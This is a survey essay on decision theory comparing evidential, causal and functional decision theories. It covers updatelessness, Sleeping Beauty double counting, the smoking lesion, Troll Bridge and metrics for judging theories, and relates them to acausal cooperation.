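
*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (Schmied, 2026) proposes treating updatelessness as a separate subject from decision theory. Decision theory would cover how an agent evaluates her options, by conditionals or counterfactuals, while commitment theory would cover which earlier plans she should keep. Everyone agrees that binding oneself in advance can be beneficial, so Schmied suggests making one general commitment, as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who had made this commitment could pay Parfit's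 driver while thinking that paying is irrational at that moment.

Schmied says that, on this view, an agent needs no commitment to negotiate with similar agents, because updating EDT already handles that. Schmied first thought ECL was an exception but withdrew this after a commenter's questions, since ECL seems to have the same structure as the twin dilemma once one has the right conditionals or counterfactuals.

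Dai objects to conceding that we should make our future selves irrational when we haven't yet ruled out a better account, in which an agent should always do what is rational. Schmied doesn't prefer the new framing either, and offers it mainly as a way to talk to people who find FDT absurd.

They find it absurd because of cases like the one Schmied adapts from MacAskill. An agent must take one of two boxes and can see what is in each. The right box will cover her living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because he expected her to take the right box. If he had expected her to take the left box, he would have left it empty. His predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases.

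An updating follower of EDT takes the right box. An updateless one considers the choice as it stood before the prediction, when a policy of taking the left box would almost certainly avoid the cleaning and carried a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning. If she would have accepted that risk then, she now takes the left box and burns. Critics use the case against FDT, but it is an equally good objection to updateless EDT, so an evidential agent who stops updating to avoid paying the blackmailer faces one of the main objections to FDT.

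### Which prior to use

An updateless agent also has to decide how far back to go in setting aside what it has learned. Demski calls this a basic problem for updateless theories, and wonders whether realistic agents have a prior at all or only a series of partly coherent beliefs. Demski has at times thought that updatelessness is doomed and that we must find other ways to get its benefits.

The exact standpoint doesn't always matter. The player in the donation game defects because she is already 99% sure of the ideal verdict, which each player matches 90% of the time. She would cooperate if she returned to a standpoint from which both verdicts seemed equally likely, or to any standpoint that gave each verdict a probability between about 2.2% and 97.8%. So updatelessness could remove the evidential variant's sensitivity to how much the agent already knows. But the player would have to forget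 a conclusion she reached by reasoning while remembering that the others are trying to reach the same one.

An agent estimating how many votes her choice brings with it could follow a rougher procedure that Demski suggests. She starts with the correlation between her decision and other people's, then asks how much it would change if she forgot "some" relevant information. Demski calls this ad hoc and says the correlation usually increases a lot. In the election with ten voters, forgetting how ten similar people had voted would raise it from about 1.2 percentage points back to 4. The procedure doesn't specify how much to forget, and two agents who forget different things may choose different policies.

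The choice of prior could greatly affect ECL. A commenter on Schmied's post argues that an agent who set aside nearly everything she had learned might have no particular reason to think that her values are common in the universe, or that agents who decide as she does tend to share them. She would then give more weight to other values, which would weaken DiGiovanni's objection that we correlate mainly with our allies.

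Schmied replies that such an agent would also have forgotten that the universe is large, and so would have lost much of the reason to consider ECL. To get the commenter's result, the agent would have to forget her own values and civilisation but remember what physicists have told her about the size of the universe. Schmied thinks this selection makes no sense. It at least needs justifying, since an agent who can choose what to forget can greatly influence what her theory recommends.

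### Double counting

The Sleeping Beauty problem gives evidential agents another reason not to update. On Sunday, experimenters toss a fair coin and put Beauty to sleep. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. Many philosophers think that when she wakes, she should consider tails twice as likely as heads, because tails leads to twice as many awakenings.

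Suppose that at each awakening she can take a bet that wins $1 if the coin landed tails and loses $3 if it landed heads. If she accepts now, she also accepts at any other awakening, so under EDT she counts $2 of winnings for tails:

2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3 = about $0.33.

She accepts, and would for any loss below $4, so she is betting at odds of 4:1. But on Sunday she would have valued the same policy at 1/2 × $2 − 1/2 × $3 = −$0.50. She has counted the extra awakening twice, once when she raised her credence in tails and again when she added up the winnings. If she had kept her credence in tails at 1/2, she would have bet at 2:1, as she would have wanted on Sunday.

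DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, presents a pair of bets, due to the philosopher R. A. Briggs, that exploits this. With one choice of numbers, the payoffs are:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet on Sunday** | Wins $17 | Loses $14 |
| **Bet at each awakening** | Loses $19 | Wins $6, twice |
| **Total** | Loses $2 | Loses $2 |

Beauty values the Sunday bet at $1.50. If she follows EDT and updates when she wakes, she then values the other bet at 2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $19, or about $1.67. So she takes both bets and loses $2 however the coin lands.

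The problem can also arise without amnesia. In an example from the researcher Paul Christiano, which DiGiovanni also discusses, an agent thinks a mathematical statement is 50% likely to be true, then checks it with a calculator that is right 99% of the time and gets the answer "true". Suppose that many copies of her across a large universe face the same bet and that she cares about their total winnings. After updating on the answer, she has odds of 99:1 that the statement is true. She then reasons that if it is true, 99% of her copies saw the same answer and will bet with her, but if it is false, only 1% did. She therefore multiplies by 99 again and bets as if the odds were 9,801:1. ECL assumes similar conditions, so anyone who uses EDT to model it has to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

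FDT doesn't automatically avoid double counting. As Hebbar points out, the problem arises because a decision gets credit for what many agents do, and FDT gives it that credit too. Hebbar sees no elegant solution within FDT and applies the same patch to both EDT and FDT: the agent never updates her credences on observations. She may still update to some extent on logical arguments, so she has to treat a calculation in her head differently from the same calculation on an external calculator. Hebbar finds this boundary arbitrary and ugly.

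DiGiovanni defends updating. If Beauty can make commitments on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet, so nobody can exploit her. If she can't, then when she wakes she has reason to think tails more likely, and DiGiovanni doesn't see why she should still choose from her point of view on Sunday. Refusing to update also makes her beliefs depend on her values and her decision theory, since double counting affects only agents who accept something like EDT and care about the others in their position. She might then change her mind about how the coin landed because she had become less altruistic, which would be odd.

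DiGiovanni adds that evidential agents who don't update in this way can also face sure losses. The economist and computer scientist Vincent Conitzer described a case where agents with different evidence make the same decisions. The usual proof that not updating is optimal assumes that agents act alike only if they are in exactly the same epistemic situation, and that they care equally about one another's payoffs. These assumptions generally don't hold in ECL, because participants have different evidence and different values.

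## Cases where functional decision theorists say conditional probability misleads

An evidential agent who stops updating refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, just as an FDT agent does. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless think that EDT has a deeper fault. They argue that conditional probabilities are the wrong tool for imagining what would happen if an agent took each of her options. When a follower of EDT imagines acting differently, she keeps every correlation between her act and the rest of the world, "even where there is no mechanism underlying the persistence". A follower of CDT makes the opposite mistake and drops too many correlations, including the one with her twin. FDT aims to keep only the correlations that exist because something else computes or predicts the agent's decision.

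In one of their examples, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. There is a tiny probability that a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, in which case she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If she is almost sure that she will take the $1, then taking the $100 would mean that a ray has probably struck her, and she would expect to lose $900. EDT therefore recommends the $1. Followers of CDT and FDT ignore this correlation and take the $100.

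An agent makes this mistake only if she is nearly certain that she won't deliberately choose the $100. If rays strike once in a million decisions, EDT recommends the $100 as soon as she gives more than about nine chances in a million to choosing it deliberately. In cooperation between similar agents, less extreme opinions can cause the same problem. The donation-game player was only 99% sure of the ideal verdict, yet EDT recommended that she defect, because she would attribute her own defection to error.

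### The smoking lesion

The traditional test case is the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. An agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

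Suppose everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Under EDT, refraining is then worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000, the same as taking one box and two boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reuse their evidential model of Newcomb's problem, changing only the variable names. A follower of EDT takes one box and refrains from smoking, while a follower of CDT takes both boxes and smokes.

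A follower of FDT takes one box and smokes. The predictor has an accurate model of her decision procedure, so if the procedure returned something else, the prediction would differ too. The lesion contains no such model, so her graph has an arrow from her decision function to the prediction but none to the cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even a follower of CDT treats the two problems differently if she can commit herself in advance. Before the predictor makes the prediction, she would commit to taking one box, but she wouldn't commit to not smoking, because this wouldn't improve her chances of survival.

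Yudkowsky and Soares's full calculation has to assume, oddly, that the agent is unsure of her own desires, because the lesion works by changing what people want. They give her two possible decision functions, one for people who enjoy smoking and one for people who don't. If she enjoys smoking, she evaluates outputs of the first function, but she doesn't know that this is the one controlling her act. She concludes that smoking is better by $1,000p, where p is the probability that she has the lesion.

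Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the smoking lesion problem is unfair to EDT. If the agent lived among followers of EDT, none of them would smoke, and smoking would not be evidence of the lesion. Her statistics must therefore come from people who decide in some other way, and she must not know this. They call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it.

### When the tickle defence works

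According to the tickle defence, the lesion can influence a deliberating agent only through something she can notice, such as a craving. Once she has noticed the craving, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion.

Suppose half of all people have the lesion. Of these, 90% crave cigarettes, compared with 10% of everyone else. Among people with the craving, 80% smoke, and among people without it, 20% do, whether or not they have the lesion. The chance of having the lesion is then 74% for smokers and 26% for non-smokers. But among people with the craving, it is 90% for both smokers and non-smokers. The table gives the values under EDT.

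| | Smoking | Refraining |
|---|---|---|
| **She doesn't know whether she has the craving** | $265,800 | $735,200 |
| **She knows that she has it** | $109,000 | $108,000 |
| **She knows, but the lesion also biases her in ways she can't notice** | $82,000 | $234,000 |

In the last row, 85% of people with both the craving and the lesion smoke, compared with 60% of those with the craving alone, so smoking is again evidence of the lesion and EDT recommends refraining. The defence therefore works only if the lesion affects her choice solely through the craving and she knows she has the craving. An agent who calculates what to do from beliefs and desires she knows she has comes close to meeting both conditions, because the lesion can affect the result only through those beliefs and desires or by disrupting the calculation.

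Some philosophers have wanted EDT to move closer to CDT in this way. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes evidentialist attempts to accommodate causal intuitions in problems like Newcomb's. But success could weaken EDT's support for acausal cooperation. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the versions of EDT that smoke for this reason also take both boxes. As with the agent who had two moods, self-knowledge can screen off an agent's choice from those of near-copies who share only her inclinations, though not from an exact twin's. The smoking lesion itself therefore has little bearing on cooperation, but the standard reply to it could remove much of the correlation that ECL needs.

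The defence also means that people's choices depend on one another without causation in fewer everyday situations. Soares has argued that such situations are common because people reveal how they make decisions. For example, a job applicant's demeanour affects both how boldly she acts and what the interviewer thinks of her. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains this more simply. If she resolves beforehand to be bold, her resolution causes her to look confident, so even CDT recommends resolving to be bold. If she arrives feeling shy and knows it, acting boldly can't cancel the impression she has already made.

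### Causal structure within conditional probabilities

A dog that wags its tail is usually happy, but you can't cheer up a dog by wagging its tail for it. A follower of EDT conditions on wagging the tail herself, given what she has already seen of the dog. She has no reason to think that this correlates with the dog's mood, so EDT doesn't recommend wagging the tail to cheer the dog up, though people sometimes imagine that it would.

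*what is causality to an evidential decision theorist* generalises this point. A causal diagram implies that certain variables are independent given certain others. Suppose an agent's credences satisfy all the independences implied by some causal diagram that includes her, and she conditions on all the inputs to her decision when evaluating each act. Christiano argues that EDT then recommends the same act as CDT would with that diagram. Any correlation between her act and something it doesn't cause must come from the causes of her act, and conditioning on the inputs removes it.

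Christiano's exceptions are identical agents and accurate predictors. In these cases, the correlation comes from a logical fact, the output of the agent's algorithm, which isn't among her inputs. A follower of EDT keeps the correlation and may even say that the logical fact causes both choices, while a follower of CDT ignores the correlation. If Christiano is right, EDT already distinguishes the twin prisoner's dilemma from the smoking lesion, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, without needing a logical graph.

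A commenter on the post objects that statistics alone can't distinguish a chain in which A causes B and B causes C from the reverse chain. Christiano replies that statistics can distinguish them once the diagram includes the agent's decision. If the decision affects A, it will correlate with C in the first chain but not in the second.

A more serious difficulty is that real agents don't know all their inputs. An agent who can't access some of what influences her has no good reason to ignore the correlations that run through it, as in the last row of the table above. Someone considering ECL is probably in the same situation, because she can't list everything that led her to find the argument persuasive.

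She can also go wrong by using probabilities that describe someone else's decision. A prediction market might estimate how the economy will do if the government adopts a policy. If governments adopt the policy mostly in bad times, the market will associate it with bad results even if it helps. A voter deciding whether to support the policy should condition on her own support, not on the government's decision. Similarly, statistics about how often strangers' choices match don't give a player in the donation game the p and q she needs unless she makes decisions much as they do.

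### Robots that don't know what they want

Demski tried to repair the smoking lesion problem by describing agents that can't use the tickle defence. In a population of robots, half love smoking and gain 10 units of utility from it, while the others lose 1. A hunter destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and every robot counts its own destruction as a loss of 100. Each robot's decision module uses its real utility function, but the module that holds its beliefs has no access to that function or to the calculation.

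Suppose the robots follow EDT and all occasionally smoke at random, say 1% of the time. If smoke-lovers always smoked, smoking would be strong evidence of being in danger. If they smoked no more often than the other robots, smoking would be no evidence of danger, and they would want to smoke. They therefore settle on smoking about 1.5% of the time, so they nearly always give up a pleasure that doesn't increase their danger. Followers of CDT would smoke. Demski adds that updateless reasoning doesn't help, because the robots have no useful earlier standpoint from which to decide.

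A published reply describes a case in which the same kind of ignorance leads CDT to the worse choice. Suppose the robots no longer care about being destroyed. Smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter will destroy, but −90 to one that survives, because it later makes the robot very ill. The other robots never want to smoke. A smoke-lover following CDT thinks it has a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover, so it values smoking at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40 and refrains. A smoke-lover following EDT reasons that only smoke-lovers smoke, so if it smokes, it must be one and the hunter will destroy it. It therefore values smoking at 10 and smokes, which is the better choice for a smoke-lover.

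According to the reply, both calculations mix two states of knowledge, because the robots multiply probabilities that treat their desires as unknown by utilities that already reflect those desires. Another participant defends CDT's answer with the story of a magic sword that helps good people but torments evil ones. Someone who doesn't know whether she is good or evil should leave the sword alone if most people are evil. On this view, the smoke-lover was right to refrain, given what it knew.

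Demski admits that these robots are badly designed. The example matters for agents who don't know their own desires, but it gives no reason to distrust the correlation between two agents who know what they want and reason alike.

### Troll Bridge

Demski says that EDT and CDT agree even about the smoking lesion, and uses Troll Bridge as a case that separates them. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, the explosion −10 and staying put 0. Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

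The agent in the probabilistic version follows EDT and is certain of everything its logic proves. Because EDT can't evaluate an act of probability zero, the agent also follows what Demski calls a chicken rule, which makes it do anything it is certain it won't do. The rule keeps a consistent agent from proving in advance what it will do, since an agent that proved it wouldn't cross, for example, would then cross. The troll blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses because of the chicken rule, so an agent with consistent logic could cross safely.

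It refuses because of Löb's theorem. For a logical system strong enough to reason about its own proofs, the theorem says that if the system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is "if I cross, I get −10". The agent reasons as follows:

1. Suppose my logic proves that I get −10 if I cross.
2. Suppose also that I cross.
3. Given the proof, I would value crossing at −10 and staying at 0, so I wouldn't cross in order to maximise expected utility. I must have crossed because of the chicken rule.
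4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if my logic proves that crossing gives −10, crossing does give −10.
6. By Löb's theorem, my logic proves that crossing gives −10.

The agent is now certain that crossing would be a disaster, so it doesn't cross. It would refuse even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, because it sees no chance of crossing safely. An agent that uses logical induction and sometimes explores at random may cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, and still stop for good when it finds the proof.

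A counterfactual agent may cross if supposing that it crosses doesn't change its opinion of its own logic. If it assigns probability i to its logic being inconsistent, crossing has an expected value of 10(1 − i) − 10i = 10 − 20i, so it crosses whenever i is below one half. But this requires a theory of counterfactuals that holds the consistency of the agent's logic fixed, and nobody has a complete one. Eisenstat's original argument targeted a proposal to define logical counterfactuals by the lengths of proofs, and variants of the puzzle defeat some other proposals. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski says only that versions of FDT "will often succeed".

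Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". Inconsistent logic plays the role of the lesion because it would cause both the agent to cross and the bridge to explode. The agent avoids crossing because crossing would be a symptom of inconsistency. Kollin doubts that the case supports the conclusion Demski draws from it.

Some readers think the agent is right to refuse. One reasons that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea and therefore proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, so it had better not cross. Demski answers with an example from chess. A player shouldn't reject a move because only someone who had lost her mind would make it, since she can't know whether the move is crazy until she works out what it leads to. Otherwise, she may avoid a brilliant queen sacrifice because poor players tend to put their queens in danger,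 and she would expect to play the rest of the game badly if she did the same. Another reader suggests that the agent's conditional is correct for a spectator, who should expect an explosion on seeing the agent start to cross, but wrong for the agent while it is choosing.

The puzzle needs only one decision-maker, but a partner could take the troll's role. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, a partner who can read the agent's code cooperates only if the agent cooperates without using the chicken rule. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and cooperating against a defector gives 0. The same six steps then prove that cooperating yields 0, so the evidential agent defects although it could have had 3. Troll Bridge is therefore relevant to cooperation between programs that inspect each other's reasoning, but much less relevant to ECL, whose participants can't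 inspect each other.

### Ideal and real reasoners

Demski doesn't conclude that EDT is wrong. In the earlier essay *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski discusses arguments that CDT and EDT give the same advice and observes that they all assume every act has some positive probability. One of them shows that an agent will accept bets that together guarantee a loss if her counterfactual expectations differ from her conditional ones. But this argument relies on consistency over time, which both CDT and EDT violate in other problems, so it may support updateless decision theory instead. Demski later stopped endorsing the direction the essay proposed.

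In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski still uses the betting argument to conclude that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones, and that EDT therefore gives the right counterfactuals. Demski calls Troll Bridge "real and concerning" but sees possible ways around it, and so treats it as a problem a good evidential theory has to solve.

Garrabrant thinks EDT is right for ideal reasoners but CDT's structure suits real ones better. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Garrabrant connects this difference to the tickle defence. An ideal Bayesian can use the defence, but every real agent has some strange beliefs that no Bayesian would have, and pretending to be ideal could be catastrophic for it. Demski calls this tension "Scott's Paradox" and expects it to disappear once researchers have a concept of ideal rationality that limited agents would do well to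 follow.

This supports using conditional probabilities to model what well-informed agents should do in acausal cooperation more than it supports building an AI system that acts on whatever conditional probabilities it has. Relying on causal structure doesn't fully solve the problem, because ordinary causal decision theory would discard the correlation between twins in a prisoner's dilemma along with the misleading correlations.

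### Cooperating for the wrong reason

Some people who prefer a functional approach think a decision theory should give the reason an act is right as well as the correct verdict, and they don't think an act is right because it is good news. They would rather the agent cooperated with her twin because the reasoning they share determines what both of them do. Aryal and colleagues made this kind of complaint about EDT agents in Newcomb's problem.

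A reason might be wrong because it would lead to mistakes in other cases. A student who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes gets the right answer, but the method fails for most fractions. If this is what the critics mean, their objection depends on whether evidential reasoning really fails in the smoking lesion, the cosmic ray problem and Troll Bridge, and evidentialists have answers to at least some of these.

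Alternatively, the objection might be that EDT's reason for cooperating misdescribes the situation. It would be strange for an agent to cooperate if she thought of cooperating as a mere symptom, like someone who puts on rouge because healthy people have rosy cheeks. But an agent who follows EDT can believe everything an FDT agent believes about the calculation she shares with her twin, and this belief is why she expects her twin to match her. EDT's formula doesn't mention the calculation, but her credences reflect it. The two agents then have the same beliefs and do the same thing, and differ only in how they would justify it, so a researcher who wants to predict whether they cooperate can ignore the difference.

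The reasons that EDT and FDT give for cooperating could lead to different acts if an agent didn't know why her partner's choices matched hers. Suppose a stranger has made the same choice as she has in a thousand games. A follower of FDT wants to know whether the stranger reasons as she does or whether something else, such as a shared lesion, causes both their choices. A follower of EDT also cares about the explanation, because it affects whether their choices will still match when she deliberates. But if both followers became certain that a hidden lesion was responsible and that deliberation couldn't disturb the match, the follower of EDT would still cooperate and the follower of FDT would defect.

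It is hard to say which of these two explanations applies to ECL. The considerations that persuade distant agents come before both choices, as a lesion does, but they are also part of the agents' reasoning, which a lesion is not. A functional theorist who wants to support ECL has to explain why this difference matters, since being persuaded by the same argument otherwise resembles having the same lesion.

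### Judging theories by how well their followers do

When intuitions about cases conflict, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend comparing the utility that each theory's followers actually obtain. They prefer this test to dominance arguments because every theory has its own notion of dominance. Defenders of two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, for example, say that it dominates one-boxing because it pays $1,000 more whatever the boxes contain. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this argument holds the contents fixed while the act changes, as CDT does. If the prediction instead changes with the output of the agent's algorithm, one-boxing yields more.

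Functional decision theorists accept that no theory can win everywhere. For example, a mind reader could give $1,000,000 only to people who follow EDT, or only to those who always choose the alphabetically first option. So they compare theories only on "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in that problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair, and say they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

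Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that their definition of a fair problem is still inadequate. Suppose someone punishes anybody who acts as a copy of a certain FDT agent would. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but the FDT agent always receives it, while others can escape. It seems fairer to compare her with a CDT agent who is punished for acting as a copy of himself would, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no general way to match up problems like this. Skalse's *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (2021) gives a recipe for constructing a problem case against any decision theory. One way to resist it is to define more carefully when two agents face equivalent problems. Skalse considers a definition that would work, but it would also change how we compare theories in Newcomb's problem.

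Defenders of CDT already dispute that comparison. Schwarz calls it standard doctrine that being irrational can be better, for instance when a reputation for irrational stubbornness would deter a blackmailer. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells distinguishes doing well because of opportunities from doing well because of decisions. Someone facing a full box has a better opportunity than someone facing an empty one, so her wealth doesn't show that she chose better. Wells then presents a new problem in which the argument from wealth counts against EDT, and Wells argues that in this case the argument is sound.

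Isaacs and Levinstein also think their torture case reveals a flaw in the argument that EDT is better because its followers end up richer. Paying doesn't make torture any less likely, and people who pay lose $1.09 on average, so EDT's followers end up poorer in this case.

Results also depend on whom we count. Suppose a perfect predictor lets every two-boxer play Newcomb's game but only one in 10,000 one-boxers. Among those who play, one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,000. If we also count those who never play, one-boxers average $100 and two-boxers still average $1,000.

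In *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.*, Oesterheld argues that there is no agreed way to tell which theory does better, even in a single problem. Choosing a measure of performance is probably as hard as choosing a decision theory, and each plausible measure corresponds fairly directly to a plausible theory. The table gives three measures, which favour EDT, CDT and FDT respectively.

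| What we compare | Who does better in Newcomb's problem | Who does better in the smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| **People who happened to choose each act** | One-boxers | Non-smokers |
| **People to whom we assign an act at random, after the prediction or the lesion** | Two-boxers | Smokers |
| **People to whom we give a decision procedure before the prediction** | One-boxers | Smokers |

Yudkowsky and Soares use something like the last measure when they claim that the best agents take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem. A follower of EDT or CDT could reasonably ask why that measure is the right one.

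Jesse Clifton and a co-author likewise argue that "winning" is very little help in choosing between these theories. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* reluctantly agrees, since its author finds one-boxing very appealing. It adds that one-boxers needn't outcompete two-boxers even in material terms. A follower of CDT who expects to meet predictors can commit to one-boxing beforehand, and some learning programs learn CDT-like behaviour from their rewards.

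This dispute directly affects acausal cooperation. In a donation game where all twenty players defect, each receives $5. If one player adopts a theory that tells her to cooperate, she loses her $5, but if all twenty adopt it, each gains $33. Anyone judging the theory by the players' winnings must first decide how many others to imagine changing along with the first player, and EDT, CDT and FDT disagree about this.
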